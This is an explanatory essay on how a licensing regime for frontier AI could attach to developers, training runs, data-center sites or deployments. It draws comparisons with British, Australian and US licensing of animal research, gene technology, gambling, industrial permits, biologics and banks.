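# Licensing frontier AI: developers, training runs, sites or deployments

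## What a license is and what it can attach to

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence. Under a licensing system, a company would need permission from a public authority before building or releasing such a model, much as an electricity company needs permission before running a nuclear reactor. Governments already license doctors, pilots, pubs and radio stations, but frontier AI is harder to license because one company may own the computers, another may train the model on them, and the model may keep changing every few weeks after its release. A legislature that wants a license must therefore decide whether it applies to the company, the individual training run, the data center, or the release of the finished model.

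### How the idea entered politics

Licensing became a prominent proposal on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the license (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea and compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

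The three who favored licensing had somewhat different things in mind. Altman's "effort" is a development project, Graham's plant is a place, and a drug under review is a product. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what a law would regulate, and Altman proposed a threshold based on either the amount of computing power, which he thought easiest, or a list of dangerous capabilities, which he thought more accurate. A threshold determines which models the law covers, but not whether the license is for the company, the training run or the release.

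In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation with licensing as its first item, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Senator Blumenthal's office is ambiguous about whether the license would attach to the company or the model. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was OpenAI's GPT-4), or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would "register" with an independent oversight body. The license would depend on whether the developer maintained programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took this to mean licenses for advanced models, while CSET, a research center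 at Georgetown University, wrote of licensing firms. Researchers were no more definite, with Anderljung and colleagues proposing licenses for "development and/or deployment" in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), according to the summary in *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025).

Some people reject AI licensing altogether. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has issued more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. He wrote in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that commercial radio licenses had ended up serving the businesses that held them, and he recommended standards and a regulator for AI, but no license. A Hoover Institution paper reports that a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators and expressly rules out any reading that would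 authorize mandatory licensing.

Even so, much of the argument since 2023 has concerned what to license. Wheeler's objection seems strongest against a license that decides which companies may compete, and weaker against one that only the owner of a data center must hold. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubted that the AI model is always the right target in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They suggested that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may do more to stop someone from making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Part of their case was that the chatbots of 2023 offered little on the subject that Wikipedia did not. That comparison is now old, but the point about laboratories does not depend on it.

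### Permission and its weaker relatives

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that would be illegal without it. The authority can attach conditions to the license and can withdraw it. In the Brookings essay, Wheeler traces the word to the Latin for "it is allowed" and the practice to 1217, when a revision of Magna Carta required a license for transfers of crown land. In 1552 Parliament extended the practice to alehouses to control disorder in them. A license gave an alehouse keeper a privilege and made him partly responsible for how his customers behaved.

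*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing alongside three similar duties. Disclosure requires a company to share information about its system with the public, while registration requires it to give information to the regulator. In an audit, an auditor checks whether the system complies with rules or standards, before or after release. Liability can be added to this list, since a court may order a company to pay after its product has done harm. Unlike licensing, none of these four on its own requires the company to wait for approval.

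Registration is hard to distinguish from licensing. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that a government may back registration with a ban on unregistered models, which, like a licensing requirement, makes it illegal to act without the right paperwork. But a company that must register can go ahead once it files the form, even if officials object to its plan, while a company that needs a license must wait for the authority's consent, which may be refused.

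A requirement is a license if a company may not start until the regulator approves, even if the statute calls it registration. A "license" that the regulator must issue to anyone who completes the form is only registration. By this test, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposes a real license although it uses the verb "register", because applicants have to meet conditions and the oversight body can audit them. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a white paper from May 2023, lists advance notice of large training runs among the requirements of a licensing regime, but notice alone is registration.

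A license can be combined with other duties, such as safety standards and independent audits. Altman asked for all three together, and a regulator may well want an audit as evidence before it grants or renews a license.

### From the computing cluster to the updates

Developing a frontier model starts with building or renting a cluster of many thousands of specialized chips. Microsoft built one with more than 10,000 graphics processors west of Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and OpenAI's staff in San Francisco used it remotely to develop GPT-4.

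The next step is pretraining, in which the training software sets the model's parameters, also called weights, to random numbers and then adjusts them as it processes a very large amount of text and other data. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples and on feedback about its answers, so that it responds usefully and refuses harmful requests.

At this point the developer has a working model that it has not released to the public. Its staff can use the model for tests or for ordinary work such as writing code, which is called internal deployment. The interval before release can be long. In Hendrix's transcript, Altman says OpenAI spent well over six months on evaluation and safety work before releasing GPT-4.

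A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on servers and let customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for download, as Meta did with its Llama models. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The model can serve customers from different servers than the ones used to train it. GPT-4 ran in data centers in several countries, and Microsoft notes that running it did not require the highly specialized equipment that training did. After release, the developer corrects faults, adds tools or trains the model further.

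A state could demand its consent before any of these steps. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, groups them into three stages: the acquisition and setup of hardware, training, and deployment. Smith illustrates the scheme with the two companies just mentioned. Microsoft would hold a license approving its high-performance data centers for training. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a frontier model in one of them, then for another license to deploy the trained model to customers. The scheme is attractive because each requirement falls on the party that can meet it, since Microsoft controls the building and the network while OpenAI controls the training and the tests.

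Smith would accept fewer than three licenses. A government could grant a single license before development begins, with duties that last through training and deployment. Or it could require a license only for deployment, and refuse it to a developer that had trained its model carelessly. But he points out that under deployment-only rules, a rival country can steal the model from a poorly secured cluster during training, before the developer has applied for a license. Refusing the license afterward would not recover the stolen weights, though the prospect of refusal might push a developer to secure its cluster in time.

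Microsoft had proposed a similar scheme seven months earlier. Developers would need a license to train and deploy powerful models, and data center operators would need a separate one, with requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture. Microsoft owns data centers, so it stands to gain from a rule that developers must use licensed ones, though its proposal would also let developers build their own and qualify for a license.

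Smith's three stages are perhaps too few. He describes deployment as the point at which the developer puts the model to its intended purpose, and his examples are all of release to outside users, so months of internal use don't fit clearly into either his second stage or his third. Updates are also a problem. He wants tests and monitoring to continue after release, but a duty to keep testing under an existing license differs from a duty to apply for permission again.

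### Four objects and two kinds of test

Smith's stages give three things a license can attach to, and the company itself is a fourth. A site license is permission to operate a particular data center for training or running frontier models. A training license is permission for one training run, or for a defined program of runs. A deployment license is permission to put a particular model into use. A developer license is permission for a company to develop frontier AI at all, whichever models it trains and wherever it trains them. Developer licensing is one form of what lawyers call entity-based regulation.

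What a license permits is distinct from what the regulator examines before granting it. A driving examiner applies a person-based test of whether the applicant can drive, and the license then covers any ordinary car. An elevator inspector applies an installation-based test, because the cable, brake and alarm have to work whoever owns the building. Passing one kind of test is poor evidence of passing the other, since a careful driver may have a car with worn brakes.

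For frontier AI, a person-based test would cover the applicant's competence, honesty, finances, management and record, and it suits the developer license. An installation-based test would cover containment, security and emergency arrangements, and it suits the site license. Training and deployment licenses can borrow from both, but they also need criteria for the training run as a plan and the model as a product. In the Brookings essay, Wheeler gives the toy Tickle Me Elmo as an example of a product test. The toy emitted a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC criteria, which concerned its effects rather than its maker.

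### One developer at a rented site

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 AI chips at another company's site and uses them to train a large model with 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The number of operations is the model's training compute, which many laws use as a threshold. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about 29 days. The developer then trains a smaller model to reproduce the large model's answers, a process called distillation. Employees use both models internally for two months. After that, the developer releases one of them and updates it every few weeks.

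| License | Who applies | What is illegal without it | What the regulator mainly examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer license | The developer | Developing frontier AI at all | The company |
| Site license | The owner of the site | Frontier work in that data center | The place and its equipment |
| Training license | The developer | Starting the 10^26 FLOP run | The plan for the run |
| Deployment license | The developer | Putting the model into use | The model |

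A refusal has a different effect in each of the four rows. A company refused a developer license can never lawfully start. If the regulator refuses the site license, the site's owner loses the business, but the developer can look for chips elsewhere. Refusing a training license stops this run, but the company can still train a smaller model. If only public release requires a license, a refusal comes after both models exist and the staff have worked with them for two months.

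The smaller model could fall below a compute threshold while keeping much of the larger one's ability, because distillation may take far less computing power than the original run. Guha and colleagues foresaw a related maneuver, in which a developer builds several models under the threshold and combines their outputs. With an update every three weeks, requiring a separate deployment license for each version would mean about seventeen applications a year. A license for the first version alone would soon cover a model that no customer still uses.

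## Laws that test the person and the place separately

When a developer rents another company's data center, a regulator has to judge two organizations and may approve of only one. Legislatures faced the same problem with laboratories, casinos and factories long before AI, and have dealt with it in different ways. Britain requires separate licenses for the people who experiment on animals, the projects they carry out and the buildings they use. Australia divides its controls on genetic engineering in a similar way, as Britain does for gambling. An English factory needs only one environmental permit, but the regulator examines both the company and the equipment before granting it. The United States licensed biological medicines and the plants that made them separately until the 1990s.

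### Three permissions for one injection

Under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, a researcher at a British university who wants to inject mice with an experimental drug needs a personal license for that kind of procedure on that kind of animal. A project license must also authorize the program of work that includes the injection and name the place where she gives it. That place normally needs its own establishment license. The Home Office, the interior ministry, issues all three licenses in England, Scotland and Wales, according to its *Research and testing using animals*.

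For the personal license, officials assess the researcher. She must be at least 18 and have suitable education and training, and the laboratory's training officer must endorse her application. Once licensed, she works under supervision until she has shown that she can do each procedure competently, according to the Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (2014). Much of the judgment about her skill is therefore made by colleagues who watch her work.

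The project license depends mainly on the work. Officials weigh the animals' likely suffering against the expected benefit of the research, and check whether the researcher could get the same result with fewer animals or none. They also check that the applicant has the training to design the research program. The license always belongs to one named person, not to a university or research group, but it can cover a broad range of work. The Home Office gives the example of an entire program to develop a new drug, with various species and a large team.

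A company or a university can hold the establishment license. An inspector visits before the Home Office grants the license, which lists the areas where staff may keep, use or kill animals. The holder must name suitable people to oversee the animals' welfare, give veterinary advice, supervise training and ensure compliance. Under section 2C of the Act, the minister must be satisfied that both the holder and the place comply, so even the license for the building includes a test of the people who run it.

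Establishment and personal licenses continue until the Home Office revokes them. Inspectors normally review an establishment at least once a year, and the Home Office reviews a personal license at least every five years. A project license lasts at most five years. The difference seems sensible, because a building changes slowly, while the case for an experiment weakens as soon as someone finds a way to do it without animals. If that happens partway through a project, the Home Office can require changes to it.

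Most changes reopen only the license they affect. If the holder of a project license dies, the license ends, but the Home Office can let the establishment continue the project for another 28 days. If an individual who holds the establishment license leaves, the establishment must name a replacement within about 24 hours. A takeover may require a new establishment license, though officials can amend the old one if they are satisfied with the new company. The establishment also needs a license amendment before it keeps animals in an unlisted area or brings in a new type of animal.

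Suspension separates the person from the place less clearly. If the Home Office suspends one researcher's personal license, her colleagues can carry on, but if it suspends the establishment license, all the personal and project licenses there become invalid and every procedure has to stop immediately. This makes sense if the ventilation has failed, but the Home Office can also suspend an establishment license because there are too few trained staff, and that stops the well-run projects too.

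Requiring three licenses does not guarantee that anyone outside the laboratory checks compliance. Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, reports in *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches* that laboratories disclosed 69% of the breaches that came to light in 2024. The regulator carried out 68 audits that year, and audits uncovered 3% of the cases. The group concludes that many breaches probably go undetected. The figures are consistent with that, but they could also mean that honest laboratories report faults before an auditor arrives. Either way, the system depends on the license holder's honesty, which is one reason to test the holder as well as the building.

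### Organizations, laboratories and dealings in Australia

In Australia it is illegal to work with a live genetically modified organism unless the Gene Technology Act 2000 authorizes the work. The Act calls such work a "dealing", which covers experiments as well as breeding, growing and importing. A single official, the Gene Technology Regulator, accredits organizations, certifies laboratories and licenses individual dealings. This full procedure is for work that could do more harm. Dealings on an official list of low-risk work need no license, but a biosafety committee must assess them first.

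In deciding whether to accredit an organization, the Regulator mainly considers whether it has, or can get, a properly supported biosafety committee, rather than its general character. Accreditation also brings continuing duties, which the Regulator can vary, according to the *Guidelines for Accreditation of Organisations* (2021) from the Regulator's office (OGTR). Certification concerns a particular facility, which must meet published requirements for a given level of containment. The Regulator has 90 days to decide either kind of application. One organization can have many facilities. Curtin University, for example, has one accreditation and several certified laboratories.

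The Regulator bases the license for a dealing on a risk assessment and may grant it only if the risks to people and the environment are manageable. The Regulator must also find the applicant suitable, considering past convictions, licenses revoked by other authorities, and the applicant's capacity to meet the conditions. The closest thing to a test of character is therefore part of licensing the work, and accreditation omits most of it. A legislature that copied only the names of these permissions could easily put the tests in the wrong places.

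The Act also distinguishes contained work from the intentional release of an organism into the environment. A company with permission to grow a modified crop in a sealed greenhouse needs different permission to plant it in a field, and the Regulator consults the public before deciding whether to grant it. Releasing an AI model that had only been deployed internally is a similar step. In both cases, recall goes from easy to hard, and it may become impossible for a self-seeding plant or a model with open weights.

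A license for a dealing lasts for the period the Regulator specifies in it. If it specifies none, it lasts until the holder surrenders it or the Regulator suspends or cancels it. To transfer a license, the holder and the new organization apply together, and the Regulator again considers whether the new organization is suitable and whether the risks remain manageable. Staff who move to another building that needs certification cannot rely on their old laboratory's certificate. The Regulator has to assess that building, even if the people and the experiment stay the same.

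### Casinos and betting shops

Britain's Gambling Act 2005 creates three kinds of license, issued by two levels of government. The Gambling Commission, the national regulator, grants operating licenses to businesses and personal licenses to some of the people who work in them. Local authorities license the premises. This division matches what each body can find out, since a national regulator can examine a company's finances and a council is likely to know whether a proposed betting shop is next to a school.

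For an operating license, the Commission considers the applicant's integrity, competence and financial circumstances. It can also look at the people behind the company, which makes it harder for a disreputable owner to get a license by appointing a respectable manager. Personal licenses cover directors, managers, and staff who handle the money or can influence the outcome of a game. For a premises license, the council considers whether gambling there would be reasonably consistent with the aims of the Act, which include preventing crime and protecting children. The council cannot refuse a license because it thinks the town already has enough betting shops.

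Operating and personal licenses last indefinitely, as Hinckley & Bosworth Borough Council's *The Gambling Act 2005* sets out, but the Commission can review them and then suspend or revoke them. A premises license ordinarily has no fixed end date either. An operating license is tied to who controls the company, so when someone takes control of a licensed company, it has five weeks to surrender the license or ask the Commission to let it continue. A premises license can pass to another operator but not to another building.

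An online casino needs an operating license but no premises license. The premises test is meant to control what happens to customers who walk in, and an online casino has none. A data center has no walk-in customers either, so this reason for licensing a place does not apply to frontier AI. A site license for AI needs a different reason, such as the risk that an intruder copies the model's weights.

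### One permit with two tests

A company that operates a chemical works in England needs an environmental permit, for which it makes a single application. The regulator must assess the operator, including its management, technical competence and record. For larger industrial installations, it must also set conditions based on the "best available techniques", the most effective methods of preventing or reducing pollution that the industry can adopt at a tolerable cost. The regulator judges the operator and the installation separately, so strength in one does not make up for failure in the other.

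The permit normally continues until the regulator revokes it or the operator surrenders it. To surrender a permit for an industrial installation, the operator must show that it has dealt with any pollution risk and returned the site to a satisfactory state, so its responsibilities do not end when the installation closes. A site license for AI might similarly require a developer that moves out to prove that no copies of the weights remain there.

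When a company sells the works, the regulator must assess the new operator, but the sale does not by itself reopen the question of whether the furnace uses the best available technique, because the furnace has not changed. Under *The Environmental Permitting (England and Wales) Regulations 2016*, the old and new operators normally apply together to transfer the permit. The new operator can apply alone only if the old one was a single individual who has disappeared, so the buyer of a company's works needs the company to join the application. The regulator must refuse the transfer if it considers that the new operator would not really be in control of the works or would not run them in accordance with the permit. The conditions on the furnace pass to the new operator with the permit.

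If the same company wants to replace the furnace, it may need to vary the permit, and the regulator then examines the furnace rather than the company. The regulator must also revisit the conditions when the official view of the best techniques changes, even if nothing at the works has changed. A change of owner and a change of furnace therefore lead to different inquiries under a single permit. A joint license for an AI developer and its data center could work the same way. A sale of the company would reopen the test of the company, and a new network would reopen the test of security.

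The English system assumes that the regulator can identify one operator, which is harder when a contractor does the work. Defra's *Technical Annex*, an environment ministry document on taking water from rivers, requires the operator to be the party in control and to be able to prove it, for example with a contract that sets out each party's responsibilities. A tenant in a data center would find this difficult. It controls the training run, but its landlord controls the doors, the power and part of the network, so no contract can make either of them the operator of the whole.

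### Why the United States merged two licenses

Biological medicines, or biologics, include vaccines, blood products and antibodies. A manufacturer in the United States once needed a product license for the medicine and an establishment license for the plant. In May 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) abolished the separate plant application for four groups of products. FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) explains that manufacturers had become much better at controlling their processes and analyzing the resulting products, and that the agency had more than ten years' experience with these products. The agency could now judge most of them by testing the finished product, without a long separate file about the plant.

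The FDA also wanted to reduce paperwork and bring biologics into line with ordinary drugs. The biotechnology industry claimed that preparing an establishment application could add substantially to the cost of an approval, but the FDA gave no figure for the saving. The agency expected 15 applicants a year under the new procedure and estimated that each application would take 40 hours. All seven comments on the proposal were favorable, but they came from groups whose paperwork the rule would reduce: manufacturers, a blood establishment and a trade association.

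Contract manufacturing was another reason. Under the old rules, every outside plant that did a significant part of the manufacturing needed its own license. The new rules let one applicant hold the license and take responsibility for plants it did not own, so the contractor no longer had a license of its own to lose. The change probably helped small companies that had invented a drug but could not afford a factory.

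The FDA at first kept requiring the two applications for vaccines, because safety is critical in products given to healthy people. It also kept them for blood products. Tests on the finished product might miss contamination with an infectious agent, so the agency still wanted detailed information about the plant and its controls. In general, a good reason to inspect a place is that tests of the product can't detect some problems. Theft of an AI model's weights is one such problem, since no test of the finished model can reveal whether somebody copied them during training.

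Congress passed a statute on biologics licensing in 1997, and the FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) extended the single license to all biologics. The FDA expected this to simplify applications and reduce paperwork for the industry and itself. Existing pairs of licenses became single licenses on December 20, 1999, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

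Manufacturers gained a simpler procedure, and the tests largely survived. Under the 1996 rule, approval still meant that both the plant and the product had met their standards, and inspectors still visited. In 2019 the FDA replaced the special timetable for inspecting biologics plants with a risk-based schedule, but kept its power to inspect them under other statutes. The merger did eliminate the separate license for the plant. Suppose five companies use the same contract plant and its sterile room fails. Under the old system, the FDA could act against one establishment license. Now it has to use its general powers over the plant or deal with the five companies' licenses. That loss may be small for an agency with strong inspection powers, but a new AI regulator might lack such powers and so have more need of a separate license.

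### Which test catches which failure

A test of the person helps guard against dishonesty, incompetence and lack of money. It can keep out a developer that hid earlier accidents, and it can discourage an owner who might cut the safety budget after getting the license. But it reveals little about physical faults, such as a door that does not lock. A test of the place finds those faults, even if the regulator has misjudged the company. Neither test screens out bad plans, because competent people in a secure laboratory can still propose an experiment whose harm outweighs its benefit. This is why British law also has a project license.

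A good operator can fail because it works in a bad building, which it often has no power to repair. An AI developer may vet its staff and test its models carefully, but still have its model weights stolen by an intruder who got in through its landlord's network. Denying that developer a license would punish the wrong company, and its promise to improve security would do little, since the landlord controls the network. Where one company owns the data center and trains the models, this reason for separate licenses mostly disappears, and the English kind of joint permit looks more attractive.

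Separate licenses let a regulator stop one part of an operation without stopping the rest, but only if the law does not link them too tightly. A British council can close one betting shop while the rest of the chain stays open, but the whole chain must close if the Commission revokes the company's operating license. For animal experiments, the other licenses depend on the one for the building. A frontier AI law would have to decide which licenses depend on which others, and the choice matters most for a large data center with several tenants. Suspending its site license because of an intruder would halt every tenant's training. If the building also runs finished models for customers, hospitals and banks could lose service too. The law could avoid some of this disruption by letting the regulator suspend training at a site while existing models keep running.

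Testing the person and the place separately leads to duplication and delay. The Home Office aims to decide on an establishment within 40 working days and on a project within another 40, or 55 if the project is complex. A project can normally name only a licensed place, so a new laboratory might wait 80 working days, or 16 weeks, for the two decisions. Its next project would need only the second decision, which would take about eight weeks. Even that is nearly twice as long as the 29-day training run in the earlier example. An AI regulator would have to decide much faster or issue licenses that cover a program of runs, as British project licenses already cover programs of experiments.

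Regulators can avoid some duplication by reusing earlier findings. Officials who have checked a company's finances for one license need not check them again for the next, and the FDA allowed applicants to refer to information in an establishment license it had already approved. It added that this might no longer be appropriate once the information was out of date. An AI regulator would face that problem sooner than the FDA did, because an operator can replace a data center's chips and rebuild its network within the life of a license. Someone must therefore be responsible for noticing when reused findings are no longer true.

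The FDA also had trouble deciding which products qualified for the simpler procedure. It had proposed to cover any "well-characterized" biotechnology product, so that the rule would keep up with the science. After a workshop and many requests for clarification, it doubted it could define the phrase clearly enough for applicants to know whether they qualified, so it listed the eligible categories instead. A legislature that wants to exempt "well-understood" AI models from some of its tests should expect the same difficulty.

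The table gives the nearest counterpart in frontier AI for each of these permissions. The closest matches are between a site license and the two laboratory permissions (the British establishment license and the Australian certificate), because all three require a building to keep something from escaping. The license for a project or a dealing fits frontier AI less well, because the regulator of an experiment usually knows what the experiment is meant to do, while a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it.

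| Existing permission | Nearest counterpart in frontier AI | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Personal license, animal experiments | A license for staff who start training runs or handle the weights | It tests manual skill with one animal at a time; a training run is the work of a team and of software |
| Project license, animal experiments | Training license | Officials can estimate the harm in advance; a model's abilities may surprise its developer |
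| Establishment license, animal experiments | Site license | The holder usually employs the researchers; a data center may know little about its tenant's work |
| Accreditation, Australia | Part of a developer license: the internal safety committee | It leaves out most of the test of character |
| Certified facility, Australia | Site license | An organism has to leave physically; weights can leave over the network |
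| License for a dealing, Australia | Training license for contained work; deployment license for release | A licensed organism stays much the same; a developer may update its model every few weeks |
| Operating license, gambling | Developer license | Gambling does its harm through customers; a model can do harm before it has any |
| Personal license, gambling | A license for senior managers | Handling money honestly is easier to check than judging the risks of a model |
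| Premises license, gambling | Site license | It protects visitors, and a data center has no walk-in customers |
| Environmental permit, England | One license for a developer that owns its data center | It assumes a single operator in control, which a rented site does not have |
| Biologics license, United States | Deployment license that includes an inspection of the site | Each batch should match the approved product; an updated model is meant to differ from it |

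## Licensing the developer

The United States does not license AI developers, but it has licensed national banks since 1863. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters these banks after examining their organizers, managers and money. A chartered bank can launch an app or a new kind of loan without a new charter. AI developers also change their products much more often than their managers, so a license for the company could remain valid as it replaces its models.

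### From application to revocation

A law on developer licensing must first define which companies need a license. It could set a threshold for research spending, revenue or computing power, and a company would have to apply before crossing it. Companies already above the threshold would need temporary permission to operate while the regulator considered their applications, or they would have to shut down when the law took effect.

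People who want to open a national bank send the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency a business plan with financial projections for at least three years. The proposed directors and executives also disclose their work histories and personal finances. An AI developer could supply the same information, along with its safety procedures, its plan for protecting model weights and a list of past accidents. The procedures would have to be specific enough to check; for example, they might name the person who can halt a training run and list the tests staff must finish before using a model internally.

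The OCC considers whether the managers have the ability and experience to run the bank they propose, whether it has enough capital, and whether it can reasonably expect to make a profit. An AI regulator would have to consider more than these factors. The table gives one possible test for each subject.

| Subject | A possible test | What failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Ask the head of safety which releases she has delayed | She can only advise, and the sales staff set the dates |
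| Safety procedures | Compare the dates of a recent model's tests with its release date | Staff finished the tests after customers had the model |
| Security | Hire experts to try to steal a dummy file of weights | They copy it with a contractor's password |
| Finances | Check that the company can pay for testing and security for two years | It dismisses the security team when investors pull out |
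| Record | Compare its accident reports with what its employees say | It kept quiet about a break-in |

A new company has no record, so the regulator would have to look at what its managers did in earlier jobs, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) does with new banks. The OCC also approves new banks in two stages. Preliminary approval lets the organizers raise capital and hire staff, and the OCC grants the charter once they have met its conditions. A new AI company could similarly hire its security team after preliminary approval and start training models after final approval.

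The license would come with continuing duties. A new bank normally needs the OCC's agreement before it makes significant changes to its business plan, and examiners inspect each national bank every 12 or 18 months. Anyone who wants to take control of a bank must give the regulator 60 days' notice, and the regulator can block the purchase. An AI developer could face similar inspections and controls on its sale, along with a duty to report accidents promptly.

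National bank charters originally lasted at most 20 years, but Congress made them permanent in 1927. Regulators now check banks through regular examinations rather than at renewal. For the first AI licenses, a fixed term of perhaps three years seems safer, because it forces a new regulator to review every company again, even those nobody has complained about.

Short of closing a bank, regulators can order it to stop a practice, fine it, limit its growth or remove an executive. An AI regulator could suspend a developer's right to train new models but let it keep offering its existing ones. Revoking a license is harder, because the trained weights still exist afterward. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes it over and protects insured depositors. An AI law would need to appoint someone to take custody of the weights and decide whether to keep the model running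 for users such as hospitals.

Continuing supervision works only if the regulator acts on what it finds. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a developer that had passed its first examination easily.

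### Why the company and not the model

Most proposed AI laws would apply to particular models or uses of them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the rules should apply mainly to the large companies at the frontier, and counted five to ten of them in the United States. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper and now works at OpenAI. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

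They propose which fact about a company should bring it under the law, and they say the duties that follow should cover the company's risky activities as a whole. They take no position on how strict those duties should be. Their examples range from publishing information about safety tests to the constant inspection and site-specific licenses that nuclear plants face. They don't propose a license, and a legislature could accept their whole argument and still decide against licensing.

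Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing or training broadly capable AI models, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Covering planned spending is useful because a well-funded newcomer could otherwise work for a year before the law applied to it. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and they suggest a legislature might count spending on computing alone.

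Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that some risks are not properties of any model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such things. Testing the company's models would reveal none of this. Models may also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable AI agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. A regulator might approve each model separately and miss what the two could do together.

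This is probably their best argument, and it supports examining the company whether or not the law also requires tests of its models. It is especially strong for internal deployment, because a company that uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets has no product for a regulator to review.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a law cannot easily define a "new model", because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software. Counting every small change as a new model would create too much paperwork, while a looser definition may miss an important change. They would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. It would also report any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or substantially increase the risk of severe harm, whatever it calls the result.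 The developer in the earlier example, which updates its model every three weeks, would then have to judge whether each update was a major decision rather than whether it was a new model, so some of the vagueness remains. They accept that measuring abilities and risks would still be difficult.

Their third argument is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It had almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month, but OpenAI itself was as easy to identify as before. A dollar threshold can go out of date too, because more companies exceed a fixed amount as spending on AI grows. Still, legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the technical details of its models.

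Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law regulates largely as companies, and contrast them with drug makers, which need approval for each drug. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is more like the bank, since an intruder or a careless update could affect millions of users at once. The comparison fits open weights badly, because a model that people have already downloaded is more like a drug that has left the factory.

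### Split companies and dangerous small ones

A spending threshold gives companies a reason to divide their spending. A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year could move half of its research into a new subsidiary, so that each company spends $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with this kind of evasion. Bank regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and labor law can treat linked businesses as a single employer. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden split would also be easy to notice. A draft federal statute by Ball defines an "affiliate" in terms of direct or indirect control, the kind of wording that would let a regulator add the two companies' spending together.

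The reply works for subsidiaries but less well for partners. A startup might spend $700 million on research while an independent cloud company provides it with $600 million worth of computing for a share of future profits. Neither company controls the other, and neither has spent $1 billion. A law could solve this by counting the market price of all computing a developer receives, whoever pays for it.

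A harder objection is that a small company, or one well behind the frontier, might build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest companies would not be enough if many smaller or less advanced developers' models could help make biological weapons. But they argue that those rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose distinctive risks. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms built the dangerous models. Beyond that, they say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

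That is a fair defense of company rules as one part of a system, but it leaves a large gap. The 29-day training run in the earlier example uses 100,000 chips for a total of about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A company could do this run and spend $800 million on everything else without reaching the sample threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention an alternative trigger that covers any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. This would close most of the gap but bring back the problems of counting training compute.

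### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once tried to regulate medical software roughly the way a developer license would regulate AI. Developers can update an app every few weeks, but the FDA's system for reviewing medical devices was developed for physical products that change slowly. In 2017 the agency began a pilot program to "precertify" companies. If it trusted the way a company made software, it would let the company sell its lower-risk products with less review, or with none before sale.

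The FDA chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a proactive culture. A good appraisal would replace part of the review before sale, and the FDA would decide how much review each product still needed based on its risk. The company would then collect data on how the product performed in use, which would help show whether the FDA had been right to trust the company.

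The pilot never became a working licensing system. The FDA had to act under its existing powers, so participants still needed the usual authorization for products that the law required the agency to review. In 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned whether the FDA had the authority to go further. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded that rapidly changing medical technology could benefit from a new regulatory approach, but that Congress would have to change the law first.

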